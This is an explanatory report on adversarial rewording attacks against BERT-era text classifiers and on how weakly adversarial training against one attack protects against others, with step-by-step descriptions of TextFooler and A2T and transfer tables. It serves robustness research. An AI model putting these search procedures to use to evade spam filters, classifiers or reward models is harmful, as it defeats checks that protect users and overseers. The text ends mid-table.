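# Why robustness training against one kind of rewording carried over weakly to others

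## Rewording attacks, robustness training and how transfer is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. The label should stay the same when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning, but it often changes. Since 2017 researchers have built automatic procedures, called attacks, that search for rewordings a given classifier mislabels, and they have trained classifiers on these rewordings to make them robust. This training usually helps against the attack that supplied the examples, but it often gave less protection against other kinds of rewording, and sometimes none. Most of the early tests used small models such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, so their results apply to those models and not to the systems of 2026.

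The running example is a short positive review, "This film offers many delights and surprises," which Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) attacked in *BAE*. The table shows four invented changes to the sentence, each of which keeps it clear that the reviewer liked the film.

| Kind of change | The review after the change |
|---|---|
| Synonym swap | This film offers many joys and surprises. |
| Typo | This film offers many deligths and surprises. |
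| Syntactic paraphrase | What this film offers is delights and surprises, and many of them. |
| Distracting sentence | This film offers many delights and surprises. The cinema across the road shows dull ones. |

The distracting sentence is the oldest of the four attacks. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang took passages from a reading test and added sentences that shared words with the questions, and models picked their answers from the added sentences. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) counts this as the first attack on deep networks for text. Syntactic paraphrase is the rarest of the four because reliable paraphrasing programs are hard to build, as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes. Most of the evidence therefore concerns changes to words and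 letters.

An attack is a procedure that searches for a change to an input that makes the model err but leaves the correct answer the same. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The term comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to pixel values can make a network misclassify an image that people still recognize. Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts, because there is nothing halfway between "film" and "movie", and any swap may alter the meaning. An adversarial example for text is therefore valid only if people still give it the original label.

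### An attack as a search

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented an open-source toolkit that builds every attack from four parts. The goal function defines success, for instance as any wrong label. The transformation generates candidate changes, such as all the synonyms of a word. Constraints exclude candidates that stray too far from the original, for example by requiring a substitute to be the same part of speech or the whole sentence to stay close in meaning by some automatic measure. The search method determines which candidates to try on the model and in what order. The first release included 16 complete attacks, called attack recipes. In one example, a BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

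That example came from TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* Later work used it as a benchmark more than any other attack. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores but no access to its internals. It works as follows.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. This gives a ranking of the words by importance.
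2. For the most important word it collects up to 50 near neighbours in a space of word vectors and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each one into the sentence and discards those that lower a sentence-similarity score too much.
4. If any remaining substitute flips the label, it picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that hurts the model's confidence most and moves to the next word.

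Each part makes a large difference to the result. On MR, a collection of film reviews about 20 words long, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random instead of by importance, accuracy after the attack was 68.3%. When they removed the sentence-similarity constraint, it was 6.2%. A robustness figure therefore depends on the attack's search and constraints as well as on the model. Implementations of the same attack can also differ. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, PSO succeeded on 78.9% of attempts against BERT in its original publication and on 91.8% in TextAttack, whose version has more words to choose from because it pools three lists of substitutes.

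### Where the substitutes come from

The recipes differ most in their transformations.

| Recipe | Source of the changed words | Search method |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in a word-vector space adjusted to bring out synonyms | Greedy, most important word first |
| PWWS | WordNet, a lexical database of English | Greedy, weighted by each word's importance |
| PSO | HowNet, a database of units of meaning | Particle swarm |
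| BAE | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | Greedy, most important word first |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses with the word left visible | Greedy, most important word first |
| DeepWordBug | Typos | Greedy, most important word first |
| TextBugger | Typos, plus near neighbours of the word | Greedy, most important word first |

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS. For every word, PWWS finds the WordNet synonym that most lowers the model's probability for the correct label. It multiplies that drop by a weight for how much the model relies on the word, and makes the swaps in order, starting with the largest product. Names of people and places have no synonyms, so PWWS replaces them with the name of the same type that occurs most often in texts with other labels. TextAttack's implementation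 consists of a WordNet swap, a greedy search, the goal of producing any wrong label, and two constraints that prevent changes to function words and words already changed. More recently, *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) also drew its synonyms from WordNet.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, built the PSO (particle swarm optimisation) attack because WordNet offers too few substitutes. PSO instead uses HowNet, which describes words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, and treats two words as interchangeable when a sense of one has the same description as a sense of the other. For "pie" in a sentence about a pie dish, WordNet gave no substitutes. Word vectors filtered by a language model gave a handful, including "tart" and "shoemaker", and HowNet gave more than 60, including "pizza",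 "cheese" and "ham". Replacing "pie" with "ham" would be an error in a cookery text, but it rarely changes whether a review is favourable. Much of this literature relies on that looser standard, under which a swap must preserve the label but not the exact meaning. To search for effective swaps, PSO keeps a population of altered sentences and gradually moves them towards the most damaging ones found so far.

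BAE and BERT-Attack generate replacement words with a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words. These replacements fit the context but can change the meaning. If the last word of "the food was good" is hidden, for example, the model may well predict "bad". Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore filter BAE's candidates by sentence similarity and part of speech. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions, and on sentiment tasks they also remove antonyms. On the running example, BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", while TextFooler produced the barely grammatical "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

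DeepWordBug changes letters within words. By misspelling "place" and "heart", it made a classifier label "This film has a special place in my heart" a negative review. Ren and colleagues left it out of their comparison, arguing that a spell checker would correct the misspellings. One of the five operations in *TextBugger* (2018) replaces a word with a neighbour in embedding space, so training against TextBugger is not purely training against misspellings, though it is often classed as a typo attack.

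### The size of the search and the invariance set

If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, every position offers M + 1 choices, counting the original word. Multiplying over the positions and removing the one combination that changes nothing gives the number of possible rewordings:

(M + 1)^N − 1

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses the number of possible rewordings to explain why attacks need shortcuts. A text with ten replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 possible rewordings. The TextFooler attack sent BERT an average of 166 queries per MR review.

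The number of possible rewordings depends heavily on the source of substitutes. On a set of short film-review sentences, Zang and colleagues found an average of about 3 substitutes per word from WordNet and about 11 from HowNet. At those rates, ten words can be reworded in 1,048,575 ways with WordNet and 61,917,364,223 ways with HowNet, roughly 59,000 times as many.

An input's invariance set consists of all the changed versions of it on which training rewards the model for keeping its answer. For synonym attacks, *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) gives each word w_i a candidate set S_i, and an attacked text keeps w_i at some positions and takes a member of S_i at others. If a defence covers every such combination, the invariance set contains all of them, but training on attacked examples covers only the few that the attack finds. Either way,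 if the synonyms come from WordNet, the set excludes "pizza" for "pie", every typo and every change of syntax. Transfer here means protection against attack B gained by training on attack A. When the two attacks draw on different sources, transfer depends largely on how the model behaves outside the set it was trained on.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training means training on the original examples together with attacked versions that keep the original label. In the form that Yoo and Qi give, training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training texts x with labels y, of

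L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The first term is the loss on the clean text. In the second term, A(θ, x, y) is the text that the attack produces from x, and the label y stays the same. The weight α sets how much the attacked examples count, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1. Because A depends on θ, the attack should in principle run again whenever the model changes. But one adversarial example can take thousands of queries, so Yoo and Qi made new examples only before each pass through the data, and for only 20% of the texts. Jin and colleagues attacked a trained BERT once, added the successful examples to the training data and trained a new BERT from scratch, so the new model's training included no attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

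Embedding-space training avoids the search. A network first turns each word into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. This kind of training shifts the vectors by a small amount δ in a direction that raises the loss, which a single gradient calculation can find, and trains the network to give the same label. The second term of the objective becomes L(θ, e(x) + δ, y), where e(x) stands for the vectors of the text and δ stays below a fixed size. The shifted vectors generally don't correspond to actual words. The method needs little computation and no synonym list, but it covers only a small region around each text in vector space, and it is hard to say in advance how many real rewordings fall inside that region.

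### Measuring protection and its transfer

Two measures dominate. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that change a correct answer to a wrong one. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each may be attacked. If the attack runs only on inputs that the model gets right to begin with, the two are linked:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy without attack)

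For TextFooler against BERT on MR, the success rate is 1 − 11.5/86.0, or about 87%. Papers do not all use the same denominator, so their success rates are not always directly comparable.

To study transfer, researchers train one copy of a model on each attack and test every copy on every attack. They put the results in a table with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. Morris and colleagues published an early table of this kind for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, which they trained on only 3,000 sentences from film reviews. The excerpt below shows accuracy under attack (%). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

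| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 23.5 | 2.2 |
| On DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.4 | 35.1 | 4.8 |
| On DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2 | 44.7 | 13.4 |
| On TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9 | 40.1 | 29.6 |

To make such tables easier to compare, this report uses its own measure, the transfer ratio. It is the reduction in attack B's success rate from training on A, divided by the reduction from training on B. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, a ratio of 1 means that training on A protects against B as well as training on B does, and a negative ratio means that training on A made the model easier to attack with B.

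When the results are converted into success rates, 20 epochs of training on typos cut TextFooler's rate by 3.4 points, from 97.1% to 93.7%. Training on TextFooler itself cut it by 45.0 points, so the transfer ratio from typos to synonyms is 0.08. Transfer was much stronger in the other direction. Training on TextFooler cut DeepWordBug's success rate by 34.5 points, compared with 15.6 points from 20 epochs of training on DeepWordBug itself, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The experiment was small, and the ratios depend on how long the typo training lasted. With the 75-epoch typo model, they are 0.34 and 1.1.

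Measured transfer also depends on the metric. An attack's success rate ignores texts the model already gets wrong, and the TextFooler-trained model lost 15 points of accuracy on clean text. The ratio of its gain against DeepWordBug to that of the 75-epoch typo model is 1.1 by success rate but 0.78 by accuracy under attack (16.6 points against 21.3). In the same table, training on TextFooler lowered the success rate of a second typo attack, named after Danish Pruthi, from 23.7% to 15.0%, but accuracy under that attack also fell, from 59.0% to 52.6%. This happened because the model classified fewer reviews correctly before the attack, which outweighed the lower success rate on those reviews. Any claim about transfer should therefore come with the accuracy on clean text.

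Researchers also choose between replaying old adversarial examples and running a fresh attack. A replay tests the hardened model on texts that fooled the original model, while a fresh attack searches again for texts that fool the hardened model. The two tests can give very different results. On long film reviews, a BERT model hardened with A2T, Yoo and Qi's training method, correctly classified 94% of replayed TextFooler examples, but a fresh TextFooler attack still succeeded on 66% of attempts.

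Part of the reason is that adversarial examples are tuned to one model and work less well on another. Whether examples made to fool one model also fool others is the subject of a separate line of research, also called transferability. Jin and colleagues found that BERT, without any hardening, correctly classified 90.2% of the long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network. On SNLI, BERT correctly classified 67.7% of the examples that TextFooler had made to fool another network, InferSent. A hardened model also differs from the model that the old examples were made for, so some of its success on those examples would probably appear after any retraining. Measuring how much protection the training gave requires a fresh attack on the hardened model.

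Early attack papers seldom tested a retrained model against a second attack. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples and then ran TextFooler again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, and the attack had to change more words to succeed (21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR). They took this as a sign that the examples can make models more robust, but the gain is very modest for a model trained on examples from the same attack. Ren and colleagues tested a network trained on up to 4,000 PWWS examples against several attack methods, but all of the methods took their synonyms from WordNet. Yoo and Qi listed five papers from 2019 to 2021 that had mainly shown resistance to the training attack, a result they called "hardly surprising". In one of the five, Zang and colleagues did train a network on each of three word-substitution attacks and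 test it on all three. No success rate fell by more than about five points, even when the training and test attacks were the same, and a transfer ratio means little when the reductions are that small.

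## Word-substitution attacks tested against one another

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa (a 2019 version of BERT trained for longer on more text) to resist each of two word-substitution attacks separately, then tested the resulting models against six attacks. Training on one attack usually made the others less successful too, though in a few cases another attack became more successful. A direct comparison is possible for the two attacks used in training. Training on one typically gave about a quarter as much protection against the other as training on that other attack did. Later cross-tests have mostly used small models of the same type.

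### A2T and A2T-MLM

A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", is a relative of TextFooler that is cheap enough to run repeatedly during training. TextFooler's ranking of the words costs a query per word. A2T instead runs the network once forwards and once backwards and scores every word x_i at the same time:

I(x_i) = ‖∇_{e_i} L‖₁

Here e_i is the word's vector and L is the loss. The score sums the absolute values of the gradient, so a high score means a small shift in the word's vector would greatly change the loss.

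A2T starts with the highest-scoring word and tries its 20 nearest neighbours in the synonym-adjusted vector space that TextFooler also uses. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word, and their vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The whole text must stay at least 0.9 similar to the original, as measured by DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, and the attack may change at most 10% of the words. Of the substitutes that pass, A2T keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and it stops when the model's prediction changes. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268.

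The training procedure wraps this attack in a loop.

1. The model trains for one epoch on the original texts.
2. The program shuffles the training set and attacks one text after another, with at most 200 queries for each. It skips the texts on which the attack fails, and stops when the successful examples number 20% of the training set or no texts are left.
3. The model trains for one epoch on all the original texts plus the new examples.
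4. Steps 2 and 3 run twice more, each time with fresh attacks on the model as it now stands.

A2T-MLM follows the same procedure but takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for a masked word, as BAE does, and drops the word-vector threshold. Yoo and Qi included it to see how much the source of the substitutes matters.

The experiments used four datasets: IMDB (20,000 long film reviews for training), MR (8,500 short ones), Yelp (30,000 business reviews) and SNLI (550,000 sentence pairs). Each model was trained three times with different random seeds, and the attacks were run on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. During testing, A2T and A2T-MLM could make up to 2,000 queries per text, and the attacks from other papers could make up to 5,000.

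Two further training methods served as baselines. Both add roughly as many new texts as adversarial training does, but neither searches for the model's mistakes. SSMBA corrupts some of the words and uses a masked language model to rebuild the sentence. Back-translation translates each text into German and back into English.

### How much protection crossed over

The table gives attack success rates (%) against BERT.

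| Attack | Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Ordinary | 42.9 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 53.3 |
| A2T | On A2T | 12.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| A2T | On A2T-MLM | 34.5 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 47.2 |
| A2T | SSMBA | 29.5 | 21.1 | 23.3 | 51.0 |
| A2T | Back-translation | 33.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 48.3 |
| A2T-MLM | Ordinary | 76.6 | 37.7 | 47.1 | 77.9 |
| A2T-MLM | On A2T | 61.7 | 33.2 | 42.5 | 76.7 |
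| A2T-MLM | On A2T-MLM | 48.3 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 37.1 |
| A2T-MLM | SSMBA | 59.6 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 76.9 |
| A2T-MLM | Back-translation | 68.8 | 36.3 | 46.8 | 77.3 |

On SNLI, training on A2T cut A2T's own success rate from 53.3% to 15.6% but cut A2T-MLM's only from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training on A2T-MLM itself brought the latter down to 37.1%. The transfer ratio is therefore

(77.9 − 76.7) ÷ (77.9 − 37.1) = 1.2 ÷ 40.8 ≈ 0.03

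On IMDB, the same calculation gives (76.6 − 61.7) ÷ (76.6 − 48.3), or about 0.53. With the same model, attacks and training procedure, A2T training gave 53% of the direct protection on IMDB and 3% on the other dataset. The next table shows the ratios for both models and both directions.

| Trained on | Attacked with | Model | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | A2T-MLM | BERT | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
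| A2T | A2T-MLM | RoBERTa | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| A2T-MLM | A2T | BERT | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| A2T-MLM | A2T | RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

All 16 ratios are positive and none is above 0.7, with a median of 0.26. Individual ratios call for some caution, since the IMDB ratio in the A2T to A2T-MLM direction halves when RoBERTa replaces BERT. SNLI's low position is more dependable because it has the smallest ratio in every row.

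### Why the datasets differ

The SNLI task is unusually sensitive to single words. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. TextAttack's code for *A2T* changes only the hypothesis, which is usually one short sentence, and the 10% limit still allows up to four changed words however short the text is. If the premise is "A man plays a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "A man plays music", BERT might well predict "football" in place of "music", and the premise would no longer support the hypothesis. By contrast, a long review contains many clues to the writer's opinion, so one odd word rarely matters.

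Some A2T-MLM examples on SNLI therefore probably have a new correct label, and a model trained on them learns to ignore real changes of meaning. Consistent with this, training on A2T-MLM lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text by 2.4 points on SNLI, compared with between 0.5 and 1.6 on the other datasets. Training on A2T lowered its SNLI accuracy by only 0.1 points. If so, the ratio of 0.03 is low partly because A2T did not train the model to ignore changes of meaning. This explanation accounts less well for the low ratios in the other direction, where the test attack used near-synonyms.

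On IMDB, by contrast, much of the apparent transfer may have little to do with training on attacks. SSMBA cut A2T-MLM's success against BERT by 17.0 points, more than the 14.9 from A2T training, though this could count as a form of transfer because SSMBA's new words also come from a masked language model. Back-translation, which doesn't search for damaging words, cut A2T's success by 9.8 points, more than the 8.4 from A2T-MLM training. Almost any varied extra text seems to have helped with long reviews. On MR and Yelp, A2T training reduced A2T-MLM's success two to three times as much as SSMBA did. This is better evidence that learning from one attack helped against the other, although the gains were under five points.

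Dataset size may also matter. Twenty percent of SNLI is 110,000 adversarial examples per round, while 20% of MR is 1,700, and more examples of one attack could make a model more specialised in that attack. Yoo and Qi varied the percentage on IMDB and found that attacking more than 20% of the texts did not make BERT more robust. However, IMDB and SNLI differ in text length, task and size, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

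### Attacks from other papers

The harder test used four published attacks that had played no part in the training. The success rates (%) against BERT were as follows.

| Attack | Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Ordinary | 85.0 | 91.6 | 55.9 | 97.5 |
| TextFooler | On A2T | 66.0 | 90.6 | 57.9 | 92.2 |
| TextFooler | On A2T-MLM | 88.2 | 89.0 | 67.7 | 94.1 |
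| BAE | Ordinary | 60.5 | 52.6 | 37.8 | 76.7 |
| BAE | On A2T | 46.7 | 51.5 | 34.4 | 75.9 |
| BAE | On A2T-MLM | 52.4 | 43.8 | 31.3 | 60.9 |
| PWWS | Ordinary | 87.5 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 98.5 |
| PWWS | On A2T | 70.9 | 80.4 | 65.4 | 97.5 |
| PWWS | On A2T-MLM | 87.1 | 81.3 | 72.2 | 97.5 |
| PSO | Ordinary | 43.8 | 81.6 | 40.3 | 92.1 |
| PSO | On A2T | 16.5 | 73.2 | 26.4 | 89.1 |
| PSO | On A2T-MLM | 29.9 | 75.4 | 34.4 | 89.7 |

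Yoo and Qi concluded that protection does carry over, and they have a good deal of evidence for it. Across both models, the attack's success rate was lower against the hardened model than against the ordinary one in 59 of 64 comparisons. They found the results for PWWS and PSO especially surprising, because those attacks take their words from WordNet and HowNet rather than from A2T's word vectors. On IMDB, A2T training cut PSO's success rate from 43.8% to 16.5%. A2T training also raised accuracy on unattacked text for both models on IMDB, MR and Yelp, and lowered it only slightly on SNLI. In six of eight cases it improved accuracy on text from a different dataset, such as Yelp reviews for a model trained on IMDB. Together, these improvements suggest that the models probably did more than memorise the swaps A2T makes most often.

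Most of these falls in attack success were small, however. Averaged over the four published attacks and both models, A2T training cut success rates by 16.5 points on IMDB but by only 4.0 points on the other three datasets. On MR, TextFooler still fooled the A2T-trained BERT in 90.6% of attempts, and PWWS did so in 80.4%.

TextFooler's results are the most informative because it takes its synonyms from the same vector space as A2T. On SNLI, A2T training cut A2T's success by 37.7 points and TextFooler's by 5.3. The main differences are that TextFooler considers 50 neighbours instead of 20, has no 10% limit on changed words and, in this test, had more than twice as many queries. So the protection was much weaker even against an attack that used the same kind of synonyms but searched more widely.

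The five increases are also hard to dismiss as noise. Training BERT on A2T-MLM raised TextFooler's success on Yelp from 55.9% to 67.7%, and PWWS's from 67.9% to 72.2%. It also raised TextFooler's success on IMDB by 3.2 points. Yet the same training on IMDB cut TextFooler's success against RoBERTa from 95.2% to 72.9%, a better result than A2T training achieved there. The other two increases were small and came from A2T training, which raised TextFooler's success against BERT on Yelp by 2.0 points and BAE's against RoBERTa on SNLI by 0.4. Whether training on words predicted by BERT helps against synonym attacks evidently depends on the model and the data, not only on the attacks.

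The query limit may partly explain the large effect on PSO. PSO searches with a population of altered sentences, which takes many queries, and long texts need more. Against ordinary BERT, it succeeded on 81.6% of short film reviews and 92.1% of SNLI pairs, but on only 43.8% of IMDB reviews. If many of its IMDB searches were already close to the limit of 5,000 queries, a modest gain in robustness could have pushed them over it. Repeating the attack with a larger limit would show whether this happened.

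### Replayed examples and fresh attacks

Yoo and Qi also replayed old adversarial examples. For each attack they collected 1,000 texts that had fooled ordinary BERT and gave them to BERT-A2T, the model trained on A2T. The results look far better than those of fresh attacks. The figures for TextFooler (%) are:

| Measure | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old examples that BERT-A2T classifies correctly | 93.96 | 57.56 | 87.17 | 41.99 |
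| Success of fresh attacks on ordinary BERT | 85.0 | 91.6 | 55.9 | 97.5 |
| Success of fresh attacks on BERT-A2T | 66.0 | 90.6 | 57.9 | 92.2 |

The contrast is even greater on Yelp than on IMDB. New attacks succeed slightly more often than before the training, even though the hardened model classifies 87.17% of the old examples correctly.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, in effect ran a control for the replay result. They trained BERT on IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler, and then trained BERT again on the same clean data, changing only the random seed. The new model classified 76.64% of the old adversarial texts correctly, but its accuracy under a fresh attack was 1.64%. With PWWS the two figures were 69.88% and 25.61%. Their sample of 488 reviews differs from Yoo and Qi's, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a large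 part of BERT-A2T's 93.96% would have appeared without adversarial training.

A fresh attack is also harder to withstand because it can try thousands of rewordings and needs only one to work. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary RoBERTa on at least 100 versions of each review sentence, all containing typos. At the lightest level of change, the model classified 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the sentences.

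Early papers tested models either by replaying a fixed set of adversarial examples or by running a fresh attack, and several did not state which. Si and colleagues had to email authors to find out, and they list Ren and colleagues' PWWS paper among those that replayed a fixed set. They also found that models trained on adversarial examples did well on replays and poorly on fresh attacks, even when the training and test attacks were the same. On IMDB, training on TextFooler's examples raised BERT's accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack from 1.64% to 3.07%. The gain was larger on news topic classification, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 25.53% to 44.61%.

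Replaying old adversarial examples also weakens one argument that protection spreads between attacks. Yoo and Qi found that A2T training shortened the distance between BERT's internal representations of a text and its attacked version for all six attacks, which could explain why protection spreads. But they measured this on old examples tuned to a different model, so the result does not show that the A2T-trained model also keeps its representations of new attacks close to those of the original text.

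### Cross-tests since 2021

Robustness appears to transfer better when the training attack is broad. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT for one epoch on clean text and four on adversarial examples from TextFooler, then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS. The table shows the accuracy (%) against each attack before and after adversarial training.

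| Dataset | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 5.49 | 17.72 | 12.22 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 43.21 | 18.45 | 44.95 |
| News topics | 16.07 | 26.14 | 32.37 | 45.72 |

The model trained on TextFooler gained about as much against PWWS as against TextFooler, although one attack uses WordNet and the other uses word vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not train a model on PWWS, so the transfer ratio is unknown. Even the best of these models failed on more than half of the attacked texts. Training on DeepWordBug's typos produced 12% to 31% of the accuracy gain against TextFooler that training on TextFooler did, and extending the typo training from 5 to 20 epochs did not close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues attributed the difference to coverage, because the typo examples sat in tight clusters in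 the model's internal space, while TextFooler's spread more widely along the boundary between the classes.

It is less clear whether training on synonyms protects against substitutes from a masked language model. In the small experiment by Morris and colleagues, training an LSTM on TextFooler raised its accuracy under BAE from 25.5% to 39.4%, though the model lost accuracy on clean text. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) tested a program that rewrites suspicious text before it reaches the classifier. The program was trained only on TextFooler's examples but also improved robustness to PWWS, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. It helped least against BAE. The paper attributes this to BAE's use of BERT to choose words, an explanation consistent with the weak transfer between A2T and A2T-MLM.

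Later work tried to produce transfer deliberately. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) regarded A2T as the best method of training on attacked text, but added a different objective in *SemRoDe*. Their loss is the ordinary classification loss plus λ times a measure of the distance between the model's representations of original texts as a group and attacked texts as a group. SemRoDe therefore trains the model directly to reduce such distances, which A2T did as a side effect. They report that the protection extends to attacks whose vocabulary and substitutions hardly overlap with those used in training.

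Work from 2025 and 2026 has broadened the settings more than the attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still tested its method on TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all published by 2019, and explained that TextAttack offers little support for newer attacks. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, built a larger cross-table for sentiment classification in Bangla, with five models and four datasets. They trained on paraphrases, on back-translations, or on examples from all their attack families together. The average success rates (%) after training were:

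| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

Ahmed and colleagues' table shows that the choice of training attack made little difference. The BAE attack's success varied by 4.5 points between the three kinds of training, but by 24 points between the most and the least robust of the five models. Ahmed and colleagues also infer that training on one attack lowers the success of others, but the table cannot establish this because it has no row for models without adversarial training.

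In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (September 2026) report much stronger carry-over in spam filtering. They trained BERT on messages with inserted letters or invisible characters and tested it on seven other attacks, including word substitution. They call the protection "class-bounded": nearly complete for similar changes and weaker for different ones. On word substitution, the model did slightly better than one trained on all the attacks, but an ordinary BERT already classified 97.2% of those messages correctly, which left little room for improvement. The test also used 300 spam messages altered in advance, without searching for new substitutions that would fool the newly trained model. Homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, are the more informative case. Accuracy on them rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, compared with 99.5% after training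 on all the attacks, for a transfer ratio of 0.66 by accuracy.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) goes beyond classifiers and studies what it calls robustness transfer in search systems and in reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. Attackers try to get such a system to give a text a higher score than it deserves, either by editing the text's words and letters or by inserting new content.

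## AdvGLUE and the limits of robust training methods

Some training methods aim to protect a model against many kinds of rewording rather than one particular attack. They shift the vectors that represent words, or discourage the model from relying on fragile words. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tested three such methods, SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT, on text from 14 attacks. The best of the three raised RoBERTa's average score by 3.5 points, but the average would have fallen if one small task had been excluded. Each method did better than ordinary training on some attacks and worse on others.

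### Building the benchmark

GLUE is a widely used collection of language tests. AdvGLUE, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, contains attacked versions of five of them:

- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
- MNLI asks whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, as SNLI does.
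- RTE is similar but has only two answers, "entailment" and "not entailment", and only 2,490 training pairs.
- QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

The 14 attacks fall into 11 groups. CheckList and StressTest, two older collections of test cases, each supply two attacks.

| Group | Attacks | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | TextFooler | 431 |
| Typos | TextBugger | 933 |
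| Context-aware swaps | BERT-Attack | 324 |
| Knowledge-guided swaps | PSO | 496 |
| Combined word changes | CompAttack | 362 |
| Changes of syntax | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 |
| Distractors | StressTest phrases, CheckList web links | 1,013 |
| CheckList | Templates about negation and the order of events | 303 |
| StressTest | Templates about numbers | 194 |
| ANLI | Sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model | 193 |
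| AdvSQuAD | Jia and Liang's distracting sentences of 2017 | 57 |

The changes can be tiny. In one SST-2 example, BERT-Attack replaces "less" with "smaller" in a complaint that an idea is "far less funny than the original", and the models' predictions switch from negative to positive. StressTest adds a distractor phrase, such as "and true is true", to the end of a hypothesis.

The automatic attacks need a surrogate model to search against. Wang and colleagues used a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas, then filtered the results in three steps.

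1. They kept an example made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two.
2. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For attacks on whole sentences, they kept the examples that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one.

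Wang and colleagues did not apply this filter to the distractors or the human-written examples, because they already considered those valid. The final test set has 4,978 examples. It is hidden, so researchers submit their models to a website for scoring.

### What the filter rejected

The filter removed about 90% of the generated examples. On SST-2, TextFooler fooled the surrogates in 95.4% of attempts, but the rate falls to 9.0% if only the surviving examples count as successes. The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* attributes the removals to examples that change the meaning or mislead people as well as models, but the paper's own breakdown differs. The table shows the percentage of all examples generated by the five word-level attacks that were removed for each reason.

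| Reason for rejection | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
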